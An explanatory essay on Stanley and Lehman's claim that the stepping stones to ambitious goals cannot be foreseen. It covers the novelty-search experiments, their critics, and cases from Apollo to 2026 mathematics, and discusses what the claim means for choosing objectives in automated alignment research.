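# Stepping stones: whether the intermediate discoveries behind breakthroughs can be foreseen, and what that means for automated alignment research

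## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Many discoveries rest on earlier results that nobody produced with the later discovery in mind. Researchers who study innovation and computer search call these results stepping stones. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal usually look nothing like the goal, so people who pursue such a goal directly tend to discard results they need. They first made this argument about computer programs and later extended it to science funding and schooling. It also applies to AI safety, because AI companies have begun to hand parts of their safety research to AI agents, and someone has to choose the agents' goals.

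The argument goes back to Picbreeder, a website Stanley built with his students. It showed visitors 15 small pictures, all variations on one theme. When a visitor clicked on the most appealing one, the site produced 15 variations on that. Visitors could publish the pictures they had bred, and others could breed from them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, Stanley came across a picture resembling an alien's face in 2007 and began to breed from it. Another user had made the alien, and Stanley recalls in the lecture slides *The Picbreeder Experiment* that he only wanted more alien faces. Over the generations the round eyes moved down the picture until they looked like wheels, and he kept breeding from those pictures until he had a sports car.

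Stanley told his university, UCF (2015), that the car preoccupied him because he had bred it without trying to, when his whole education had taught him that people achieve things by working towards them. If he had been looking for a car, he would have passed over the alien, because it does not look like one.

### Search, objectives and scores

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, use *search* broadly to mean looking for something of value among a very large number of possible things, most of them worthless. Artists, scientists and inventors all search in this sense. Someone breeding pictures searches the set of all possible pictures, nearly all of which look like television noise.

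An *objective* is a goal that someone sets before a search begins, together with a *score* that measures closeness to it. If the goal is to get out of a maze, the score could be the straight-line distance to the exit or the remaining walking distance. A search program works with the score, so two programs with the same goal but different scores may behave differently.

A *stepping stone* is an intermediate result from which a search can reach a later one, whether or not anyone intended the later result. People can identify the alien as a stepping stone to the car only because the car exists.

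An *ambitious objective* is a goal several unknown steps away from anything that exists now. An office block is a large objective but not an ambitious one, because builders already know the thousands of steps between an empty plot and the finished building.

A *deceptive objective* is a goal whose score falls along the route to it, so following the score leads to a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. The direct approach, pulling the fingers apart, fails. Escaping requires first pushing them together, which seems to make matters worse.

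The finger trap is deceptive but very unambitious, so deceptiveness and ambition are distinct properties. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposes as a hypothesis that ambitious objectives tend to be deceptive. It also uses a looser definition, on which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary program fails to solve it in a reasonable time. That definition is awkward because it makes "the search failed because of deception" true whenever a reasonable search fails. Under the narrower definition, the claim can be tested by checking whether the score falls along a route that works.

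Most of the experiments behind the argument use evolutionary search, which imitates variation, selection and inheritance in biological evolution. The program starts with a population of candidates, often random ones, which may be pictures or small neural networks (webs of simple computing units with adjustable connections) that steer a robot. It copies candidates with small random changes (variation), ranks them by a score called fitness, and lets only the better ones reproduce (selection). Each copy keeps most of what its parent had (inheritance), so improvements can build up over many generations. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes the same loop as repeated evaluation, selection and mutation. The goal affects this loop only through selection, and a designer can replace it with something else. On Picbreeder,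 human taste replaced the goal, an approach called interactive evolution. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot stands 5 metres from an exit, measured in a straight line. A flat wall crosses that line 2 metres short of the exit. The only open route leads away from the exit at first, out to a point 8 metres from it, and then round the wall and in. Let the score be 10 minus the distance in metres. (Lehman and Stanley scored simulated robots in the same way, by a constant minus the distance to the goal.)

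| Place | Distance to exit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 m | 5 |
| At the wall | 2 m | 8 |
| Farthest point of the open route | 8 m | 2 |
| Exit | 0 m | 10 |

Suppose the robot tries a move of one metre, keeps it if the distance to the exit has shrunk, and otherwise undoes it. In three moves it gets from 5 metres away to 2, and its score climbs from 5 to 8, but then the wall blocks it. A step sideways would leave it √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, metres from the exit, and a step back would leave it 3 metres away. Both moves increase the distance, so the robot always undoes them and never gets past the wall.

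Relaxing the rule a little does not help. If the robot's closest approach to the exit is 2 metres and it may stray up to 1 metre beyond that, it can move anywhere within 3 metres of the exit on the wrong side of the wall. To escape, it would have to get 6 metres farther from the exit, going from 2 metres away to 8.

Evolutionary search tries many candidates at once, but selection by this score can fail in the same way. For example, nine of ten robots might end their run at the wall and score 8, while the tenth wanders along the open route to a point 7 metres from the exit and scores 3. If the program copies only the five highest scorers, it discards the only robot that had started on the route that works.

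The goal is harmless in this example. If the robots are scored by how far they still have to walk, every step along the open route raises their score. But computing that distance requires already knowing the route. Woolley and Stanley argue more generally that writing an effective score is much like knowing the stepping stones beforehand, and that the more ambitious the objective, the less likely anyone is to know them.

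A misleading score does more harm in some mazes than in others. Lehman and Stanley ran evolutionary search on two mazes with dead ends close to the exit. In the harder one, selection by distance to the exit produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs, no better than selection at random (4 of 40), while novelty search succeeded in 39. In the easier one, the dead ends only slowed selection by distance, which succeeded every time but needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

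### Three claims

The argument from the alien and the car to the advice that people should give up their goals is short, but it includes at least three claims that need different evidence.

The resemblance claim is that stepping stones seldom resemble the goal. It is about the past, and we can test it by tracing the ancestry of finished things. Stanley traced the ancestry of other pictures on Picbreeder and found this pattern in nearly all of them. Lehman and Stanley add that humans look little like their flatworm ancestors, and they cite John Stuart Mill, who thought it a fallacy to expect the conditions that produce something to resemble it.

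The foresight claim is that nobody can tell in advance which results will be stepping stones. Some texts state it less strongly. Stanley writes in his slides only that identifying stepping stones beforehand can be hard, while *Abandoning Objectives* says it may be "difficult or impossible" when the objective is ambitious. To test the claim, someone has to make predictions before the outcome is known and then count how many came true, because a record of which earlier results led to which breakthroughs cannot settle it.

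Lehman and Stanley use the resemblance claim to support the foresight claim. They argue that stepping stones are harder to pick out because they do not look like the objective. This follows only if people identify stepping stones mainly by their likeness to the objective, and often they do not. Steelmakers know they need iron ore to make a girder, though the two look nothing alike, because they have a theory of how one turns into the other. It is harder to say how much knowledge of this kind anyone has at the edge of a field, where the next steps are unknown.

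The abandonment claim is the practical conclusion that one should drop the goal. Stanley describes this as being willing to abandon our highest goals in order to achieve them. "Drop" could mean keeping the goal but no longer using its score to decide which results survive, or it could mean having no goal at all. It could also mean that a community has no common goal while its members pursue their own, which is how Picbreeder worked. Woolley and Stanley note that individual users sometimes arrived with an objective, though the site as a whole had none. Stanley himself wanted pictures of aliens on the day he found the car, and he let that modest goal go when something better turned up. His story supports changing one's mind more directly than it supports starting without a goal.

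The resemblance claim can be true even if the abandonment claim is false, as the finger trap shows. Pushing the fingers together looks like the opposite of freeing them, but people who understand the trap do it because they want their fingers out. Likewise, a robot with a floor plan would head for the point 8 metres away to reach the exit, and it would gain nothing by giving up the exit as its goal.

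The route is known in those cases, and a defender of Stanley and Lehman can fairly reply that it is unknown for ambitious objectives. Even without a floor plan, though, the robot could record every distinct place it has reached, keep exploring from all of them, and use the distance to the exit to decide which to try first. It would then keep the position 7 metres out without giving up the goal. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Miikkulainen, 2017) reports a similar result. When the range of possible behaviours is large, novelty search can spend most of its effort in unproductive regions. Adding the goal's score back in can direct the search towards useful stepping stones, and an algorithm based on this idea outperformed existing ones on problems that contain such stones.

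Novelty search also relies on the goal more than its description suggests. Lehman and Stanley had to check whether each robot had reached the exit to know when to stop the search. They measured novelty by where a robot ended its run because the task was to reach a particular place. When they removed two outer walls of the harder maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting robots by their distance from the exit succeeded in 2, and the difference was not statistically significant. The route to the exit was as indirect as before, but there were now endless new places to stop that were useless for reaching it.

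The abandonment claim therefore follows from the resemblance claim only if the goal's score misleads the search more than it informs it, and neither a better score nor a good record of varied results would fix this. That may well be true for some objectives, but the car example does not show that it is true for all of them.

### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. The idea has become practical because current models can do much of this work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that alignment research has to keep up because AI models now contribute to the development of their successors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical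 account of the same experiment, identify the supply of human researchers as the bottleneck. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest that in the early stages agents might optimise against alignment metrics while people set the targets and broad directions. Those people are choosing objectives in the sense defined above. They have to use stand-ins such as honesty tests, because nobody can safely put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and count how often it does. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects the choice of metrics to matter more as running experiments becomes automated. In the 2026 experiments the agents worked towards numerical scores, and Anthropic picked the problem for its first experiment partly because it had a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems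 lack.

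## The case against steering by an ambitious goal

A single score is a reasonable guide when the solution to a problem is close by. Stanley and Lehman's (2015) argument is about solutions that are far off. In *Questioning Objectives*, the opening chapter of their book, they write that objectives hold people back "in many cases", which allows for cases where objectives work well.

### The argument in steps

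1. An ambitious objective lies several steps away from anything that exists, and nobody yet knows what the steps are.
2. The stepping stones to such an objective usually do not resemble it, and the people who produce them usually want something else.
3. A score measures closeness to the objective. Without knowing the stepping stones, nobody can write a score that reliably ranks them highly.
4. People and programs that steer by a score drop low-scoring results, or never build on them.
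5. So a search steered by an ambitious objective tends to drop results it needs, and the risk grows with the ambition.
6. Novelty or interest can pick out results worth building on even when nobody knows where they lead.
7. So people who want ambitious results will do better to follow what is new or interesting than to follow the score.

The book sometimes makes a stronger claim than this. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* quotes the book's line that "No prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." Some cases fit, such as the vacuum tubes that came out of radio research and later went into computers, but a single counterexample would refute the claim. The argument only requires the claim to be usually true, because small risks at each step multiply along a route.

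Suppose each stepping stone has an 80 per cent chance of scoring well enough to survive, independently of the others. A route with two stepping stones then stays open with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A route with ten stays open with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A score that is right four times out of five would be quite a good one, and it would still close most long routes. (If many different routes lead to the goal, the odds improve, so the argument is weaker for goals of that kind.)

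The same arithmetic explains why Stanley and Lehman exempt modest goals from their criticism. When only a step or two remain, a search guided by a decent score will probably reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley also recommend using the goal's score to tune a rough solution that another kind of search has found. But people often learn how ambitious a goal was only after reaching it or giving up. A goal that looked one step away may turn out to be ten steps away, and someone else's discovery can suddenly bring a remote goal within reach.

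The first five steps show at most that the score is a poor guide. A poor guide may still be the best one available, so the advice to follow something else depends on the sixth step, that novelty or interest is a better guide.

### Following what is interesting

Stanley and Lehman want people to pursue whatever strikes them as interesting, not wander at random, and to do so without first having to explain what it will lead to. According to the Night Science podcast page *Why greatness cannot be planned with Kenneth Stanley*, Stanley objects to pressure on scientists to justify research by its hypotheses and deliverables, and wants funders to pay for exploration.

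They also want people to keep what they find, including results that look like failures. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) gives an example from Thomas Sheppard, who now works for Stanley. As a student, Sheppard interned at a company that made synthetic diamonds and used machine learning to improve its recipes. The company usually threw out batches that looked poor, but Sheppard kept analysing one strange batch, and the rejected samples turned out to be the ones the company needed. The story illustrates well how selecting by a score can discard a stepping stone, but it is one anecdote, and nobody has counted the strange batches that were rightly thrown out.

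The advice applies as much to groups as to individuals. Stanley points out that Picbreeder users got beyond random noise because they could start from what others had published. Thirty people contributed to one family of pictures. Stanley bred his car from an alien that he would never have bred himself, so he depended on someone with different tastes. He concludes that it is in our interest for others not to follow the path we think is right, because they may produce the stepping stones we will need.

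"Interesting" is hard to define, and judging a result interesting may draw on more knowledge of the goal than it appears to. An experienced chemist who finds a result interesting may be sensing, without being able to say why, that it will prove useful. Stanley grants part of this when he says that a search for novelty still uses information, though different information from that used in a search for a goal. It also matters whose sense of interest guides the search. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), AI agents chose what to breed without instructions about what to create. They often noticed interesting patterns but tended to get stuck on them, while people were better at recognising a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap.

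### Novelty search, step by step

Lehman and Stanley needed a guide that a program could compute, so they replaced interest with novelty. Stanley calls novelty a proxy for stepping stones, on the grounds that anything that behaves differently might lead somewhere. The program works like this:

1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these can be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
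2. Compare that behaviour with those of the other candidates in the population and with an archive, a stored list of behaviours that were very new when they first appeared. Find the k nearest behaviours and average their distances.
3. Let the candidates with the largest averages reproduce, with small random changes.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its average exceeds a threshold.
5. Stop if a candidate has reached the goal. Otherwise, repeat.

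The average in the second step is the candidate's novelty, written ρ (rho):

ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ))

Here x is the candidate, μ₁ is its nearest neighbour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on, and dist is the distance between two behaviours. The experimenter chooses k by trial and error.

The robot and the wall from the previous section can serve as an example. Measure where each robot stops in metres from the start, counting forwards, towards the exit, as positive. The wall is then at 3 and the exit at 5, and the open route begins by going backwards to −3. Suppose there are five robots, and the archive holds one earlier robot that never left the start, at position 0. With k = 2, the first generation looks like this:

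| Where the robot stops | Distances to its two nearest neighbours | Novelty | Score for closeness to the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the wall, 3 (three robots) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Just short of the wall, 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Behind the start, −2 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |

The robot behind the start comes last on closeness and first on novelty. If the threshold is 2, it also enters the archive. Now suppose that in the next generation three robots stop at the wall, one stops at −2 again, and one goes on to −3. The three at the wall still have a novelty of 0. The one at −2 has an archived robot in the same place and a sibling 1 metre away, so its novelty is 0.5. The one at −3 has both of them 1 metre away, so its novelty is 1, the highest of the five, although it is now farther from the exit than any other robot. Stopping at −2 was worth 3 in one generation and 0.5 in the next. Since no place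 stays new for long, the population keeps moving. (Getting round the wall takes a second coordinate, and Lehman and Stanley used two, with squared distances.)

Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why such a program need not eventually try everything. First, a vast number of different neural networks will drive a robot to the same spot, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. Second, they used an evolutionary method called NEAT, which starts with small networks and gradually adds connections, so the program tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. A two-legged robot, for instance, begins by falling over. Once the program has found several ways of falling over, staying upright for a while is one of the few new behaviours left to find.

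### Mazes and a walking robot

In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, each robot had six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the exit. A run could test up to 250,000 robots. Selection by closeness to the exit and selection by novelty used the same settings except for the score. Both methods solved the easier maze in every run, while random selection solved it in only 21 of 40, so novelty search was not merely searching at random.

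The harder maze produced the wider gap, and Lehman and Stanley varied it in several ways.

| How the program selected robots | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty of the stopping place | 39 of 40 |
| The same, with the archive limited to 250 entries | 40 of 40 |
| Novelty of the distance from the exit | 11 of 40 |
| Novelty of the stopping place, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 |
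| Closeness to the exit, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 |

When it succeeded, novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average with the unlimited archive and about 38,000 with the limited one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The runs with 11 successes separate two possible faults in the goal's score. In these runs, the program still measured each robot's distance from the exit, but it favoured unusual distances over small ones. That change alone raised the number of successes to 11, from the 4 that Lehman and Stanley report for selection by closeness in this comparison (they give 3 elsewhere). So some of the harm came from always preferring a higher score. The rest of the gap, from 11 to 39, came from what the measurement leaves out. Two robots can stop at opposite ends of the maze and be equally far from the exit, and the program then treats them as the same.

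Novelty search failed once the maze's outer walls were removed, but Lehman and Stanley stress that rewarding closeness to the exit did no better. That is a fair reply to anyone who would take the failure as a reason to go back to scoring by closeness to the goal.

The second experiment used a simulated robot with two legs and no torso. It could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground, and it had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. One version of the program selected robots by the distance they covered. The novelty version recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass every second and favoured robots whose records were unusual. Over 50 runs of each version, the best robots evolved for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those evolved for distance. The longest single walk was 13.7 metres for novelty and 6.8 metres for distance.

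The gaits suggest why. Walking requires a rhythm, but a robot that first develops one usually falls over at once and covers little ground, so selection by distance tends to discard it. More than 40 per cent of the distance runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, while 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced robots that walked rhythmically.

These experiments are good evidence that a sensible score can mislead a search and that novelty can do better, but they are weaker evidence about ambitious objectives. Lehman and Stanley knew that the maze had a way out and that two-legged robots can walk, and they chose descriptions of behaviour in which success would show up as something new. A scientist looking for an unknown treatment or theory has none of these advantages. Lehman and Stanley say their experiments on increasingly difficult problems support the intuition that more ambitious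 objectives give less informative scores. They also caution against concluding that novelty search is simply better than search by objective.

A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* suggested that a good rule of thumb would let the search succeed without giving up the goal, and mentioned A*, a standard route-finding method that works much like the record-keeping robot in the previous section. A* would easily find a route through these mazes. But Lehman and Stanley's program was searching for a neural network that could steer a robot through the maze, and nobody has a map of neural networks that shows how far each one is from a network that works.

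### Someone has to decide what counts as different

Novelty search needs a description of behaviour, which a person has to write. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, tested how much the results depend on that description. In one experiment, a program moved four points around a grid of about 100 by 100 squares, starting from one corner. It succeeded when the first point reached the opposite corner, wherever the other three were. When the description included only the first point, the search needed about 63,000 trials on average. When it included all four, 29 of 70 runs had not succeeded after two million trials, because the search could find a huge number of new behaviours that differed only in the positions of the irrelevant points.

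Success depended on which behaviours were grouped together as well as on the size of the set. Kistemaker and Whiteson next halved the set by treating mirror-image squares on either side of the line from start to goal as the same. Such squares have equal chances of leading to success, and the average fell to about 27,000 trials. When they instead halved the set by treating squares near the start as the same as squares near the goal, the set was the same size, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. A useful description has to group candidates whose descendants have similar chances of success and separate those whose chances differ. Kistemaker and Whiteson point out that nobody can calculate those chances for a realistic problem, and that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the problem.

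This objection resembles the one Stanley and Lehman raise against objectives, since novelty search and objective-based search both require the designer to know something about the route in advance. But novelty search requires less. As Kistemaker and Whiteson acknowledge, the designer only needs to know which features matter, not how they matter. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley had to see that a robot's location was important, but not that the robot should begin by moving away from the exit, which the goal-based score penalized.

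Lehman and Stanley had evidence that novelty search can work with a long description of behavior. They recorded a robot's position 200 times per run in the harder maze, which gave 400 numbers instead of 2, and the search did about as well as before. Kistemaker and Whiteson offer a less encouraging explanation. In that maze, a robot's position at one moment largely predicts where it will stop, so the extra numbers add little. The link is weaker in the easier maze, where they found that recording eight positions made the search slower than recording only the last. In a third, star-shaped maze, recording eight made it faster, and they could only speculate about why. These results would have been hard to predict.

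Searching for novelty alone still works poorly when the set of possible behaviours is large. *NOVELEAT*, a paper on combining novelty search with objectives, lists this among novelty search's drawbacks. On a task with far more possible solutions than the mazes, selecting for novelty alone did no better than selecting by the goal's score, though novelty still helped by keeping a goal-directed population varied. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search may not suit some problems, such as teaching a program to classify patterns, where nothing like walls or gravity restricts what a candidate can do.

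Their main remedy is a minimum standard. A candidate that fails it gets a novelty of zero, however unusual it is, and the rest compete on novelty as before. They compare this with natural evolution, in which an organism can live in almost any way as long as it reproduces. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that the remedy can speed up the search by shrinking the set of behaviours. But someone has to set the standard, which brings back a judgement about what the search is for. A standard that is too demanding could also exclude a stepping stone, as a score can.

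### Stanley and Lehman on AI systems that do science

Stanley and Lehman now work at Lila Sciences, which builds AI systems to form hypotheses and test them in automated laboratories. In Tech Brew's *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box* (May 2025), Stanley distinguished between solving a problem and having an interesting idea when nobody has stated a problem. He said that work on AI reasoning had concentrated on the first and had little bearing on questions such as what to study or which hypothesis to try. He added that AI was not yet reliably creative. That was a judgement about the models of early 2025, but the distinction does not depend on it, because a system could solve every problem that people give it and still be bad at choosing problems.

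By September 2026, Lila Sciences had nine people working on what Stanley calls open-endedness, meaning search that produces interesting discoveries indefinitely. One project records the ideas a language model has already suggested and asks it for ideas that diverge from them, much as novelty search uses its archive. The old difficulty remains, because two hypotheses can be worded differently and still lead to the same experiment. The team also treats judging how interesting an idea is as a research problem, one of four it planned to cover in a white paper that autumn.

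Air Street Press reports that the researcher Raileanu, drawing on Stanley and Lehman's book, proposes that AI systems for science should score candidate solutions for novelty, diversity and interestingness as well as performance. This would keep some results that a score based on performance alone would discard. But the search would then depend on the scorer's judgement, and would also favour whatever the scorer overrates.

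Lila still has an ambitious goal, its declared aim of scientific superintelligence, and it has a commercial interest in presenting open-ended search as the way to reach it. Lehman describes a portfolio that mixes highly ambitious projects with ones more likely to succeed. The team's applied work includes searches for new mRNA treatments and for quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. David D'Ambrosio, who also studied under Stanley, says a grounded goal helps focus the research, because an algorithm that works on toy problems can rest on assumptions that fail in a real laboratory.

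## The case for a fixed goal

In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, the program used the goal only to score the robots by how far from the exit they ended up. People with a goal usually also ask what they would need to reach it.

### Reasoning backwards

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw built this habit into one of the first AI programs, the General Problem Solver. It compared the current situation with the goal and looked for an action that would remove a difference between them. If it could not yet take that action, it made the missing condition a new goal and repeated the process.

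Like the robot with a floor plan, a planner who works this way can choose steps that lead away from the goal. If the maze's exit is locked and the key is at the opposite end, the planner fetches the key first.

A fixed goal also lets a searcher work backwards, which can make the search much smaller. A search for novelty can't do this because it has no goal to work back from. If every position offers ten possible moves and the goal is six moves away, a forward search may have to try 10⁶, or a million, sequences. If each position also has ten possible previous positions, searching three moves from each end and finding where the two searches meet takes only about 10³ + 10³ = 2,000 sequences.

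Both advantages require a model of the domain, because nobody can reason backward from a goal without knowing what leads to it. The planners in Stanley and Lehman's examples tend to lack such a model. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* repeats their example of someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago and would hardly have begun with vacuum tubes. That person also lacked nearly all of modern physics. A present-day research team knows far more. At the edge of its field, it will still often reason back to something that nobody knows how to get, but it will have learned what is missing.

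### Shared scores and deadlines

A fixed goal also helps people who do not work together. *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), by the statistician David Donoho, credits much of machine learning's success to what he calls the common task framework. An organiser publishes a task, such as transcribing speech, along with data to train on. Competing groups write programs for it, and a referee runs each program on test data that none of the groups has seen. The American defence research agency DARPA adopted the method for speech and language research in the 1980s, when sponsors had trouble telling real progress from a good demonstration. Groups could then see which methods worked and copy them, even if they agreed on little besides the task.

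A shared score can also make a field notice a result it would otherwise have ignored. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the objects in photographs, a neural network had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best rival entry. Most vision researchers were using other methods, but many soon switched, without needing to find neural networks interesting first.

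The same story also supports Stanley and Lehman's argument, because a few researchers had kept working on neural networks through years when other methods scored better. *Review Essay*, which received an honourable mention in a 2026 book review contest, explains what the two call the experimentalist heuristic, the rule that an algorithm's promise should be judged by its current performance. If the field had followed this rule strictly, it would have had no neural network to enter in 2012. The 2012 contest made the method's success clear, but until then researchers had kept working on it for reasons other than its scores.

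Deadlines are another reason to work directly on the results a project needs, when the team can say what they are, because chance may not supply them in time. Suppose a project needs three missing results, and chance supplies each with a probability of 5 per cent a year. After eight years, the probability of having any particular one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 0.34, and the probability of having all three is about 0.04. A team that works on each directly, with an 80 per cent chance of success each time, gets all three with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. These figures are invented, and the 80 per cent assumes that the team can say which three results it needs.

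### Which steps Apollo planned and which it inherited

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. At that point the country had put one person in space, for 15 minutes. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969.

The most important planning decision came from backward reasoning. One early plan was to land a whole spacecraft on the Moon and fly it home, which would have required an enormous rocket. In 1962 NASA chose instead to leave the main craft in lunar orbit and send down a small lander, which saved propellant. According to the rocket equation, the starting mass divided by the final mass equals e raised to the power of the change in speed divided by the exhaust speed. Going down from lunar orbit and back up takes a change of roughly 4 kilometres a second, and the exhaust left the engines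 at roughly 3. Since e^(4/3) is about 3.8, each tonne left in orbit saved the roughly 2.8 tonnes of propellant needed to take it down and back, even before counting tanks and engines.

This plan required two spacecraft to find each other and dock in orbit, which nobody had ever done. NASA therefore spent much of 1965 and 1966 practising it in Earth orbit during Project Gemini. This practice did not look much like landing on the Moon, but NASA did it because the landing plan required it.

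| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| Docking in orbit | Planned: Gemini practised it with the lunar flights in mind |
| Small lander | Planned: it followed from the decision of 1962 |
| Detailed photographs of landing sites | Planned: NASA sent the Lunar Orbiter probes to take them |
| Main engine of the Saturn V's first stage | Inherited: the Air Force had begun it in the 1950s and then found no use for it |
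| Guidance system | Adapted: MIT engineers had designed one for the Polaris missile |
| Integrated circuits | Inherited: two electronics firms had invented them in 1958 and 1959 |
| Large liquid-fuelled rockets | Inherited: Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States had built them as weapons |

Apollo could not have met its deadline without the steps it inherited, which fits the claim that people usually produce stepping stones for other reasons. But most of those people were pursuing goals of their own rather than following their curiosity. The missile engineers, for example, had different objectives from Apollo's, with their own budgets and deadlines. Apollo is therefore better evidence for a society having many different goals than for it having none.

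### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Apollo's engineers knew the physics they needed, but mathematicians can state a goal exactly and still have no idea how to reach it. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the significant zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would limit how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day.

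Alpöge had planned since his student days to attack the Riemann Hypothesis, and had tried to learn any tool that might help. He started from a version that mathematicians had already proved, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge calls the new argument a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of that version.

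Stepanov's method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If each solution is a zero of multiplicity five, it counts as five zeros, so there are at most 20 solutions. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by taking derivatives, but whole numbers do not have derivatives in the ordinary sense.

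The goal and the solved version together therefore showed what was missing, which was a counterpart to multiplicity for whole numbers. Experiments in a simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to theta lifts, which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. They then looked at chaining these lifts, with each lift imitating multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of about √X links for a sum over the primes up to X, or a thousand links when X is a million. Alpöge guided the work to the right setting and says Claude was far ahead near the end.

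The pair still depended heavily on other people's results. By Mowshowitz's account, the final run began with a result that OpenAI, a rival company, announced on 6 October, and ended 41 days later, on 16 November. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, lists theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory among the proof's tools. Mathematicians had developed these mostly for other questions. Galois representations, for instance, were central to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

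Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* tried to measure this breadth by sorting the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. By this measure the Riemann proof was the broadest. Its steps fell in 12 fields, and in 29 per cent of the cases where one step used another, the two steps belonged to different fields. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names, and Zador is not a mathematician. Zador adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

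Stanley and Lehman can point out that nobody built these tools to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Their argument explains the final 41 days less well, because a mathematician and an AI model then pursued one goal and used it to choose the right tools among them. The most useful tool also closely resembled the goal, since Stepanov had proved the same kind of statement in an easier setting.

### A fixed question can have an unexpected answer

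People can keep a question fixed while leaving its answer open. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked how quickly the work of multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers) must grow with their size. If the work grows as n^ω for matrices with n rows, the problem is to find the smallest possible ω. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Volker Strassen reduced that factor to seven in 1969, giving an exponent of about 2.81. As Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), decades of refinement had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

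The exponent is 9/4, or 2.25, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.76. OpenAI published a method with that exponent on 2 October 2026, and on 24 November it published a proof that no method can do better.

The second proof works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, applying it repeatedly would compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Companion papers show that such networks cannot be compressed that far, so the method cannot exist. The proof therefore needed work on sorting and comparing lists of words, which seems remote from multiplying matrices.

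A funder who had set the goal as "reach an exponent of 2" and scored research by the lowest exponent achieved would have seen the score improve for decades and then stop at 2.25, without learning why. The proof of 24 November would have scored nothing because it lowers no exponent, although it settles the question. A funder who had asked researchers to find the exponent, whatever it was, would have had an equally definite goal and would have counted both the faster method and the proof of its limit as progress.

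### The Fields medallists' objection

Even a good question can be a proxy for something else people want. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett's article *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* reports that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

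The medallists accept that AI can solve important problems, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. As the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) reports in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), they regard such problems as landmarks, and solving them as a tool and a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them. The medallists fear that if companies produce true-or-false verdicts ever faster, they may destroy the conditions in which ideas develop.

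The medallists value open problems largely for what this report calls stepping stones, the intermediate discoveries people make while trying to solve them. A system that reaches the goal without leaving stepping stones people can use improves the score but loses much of that value.

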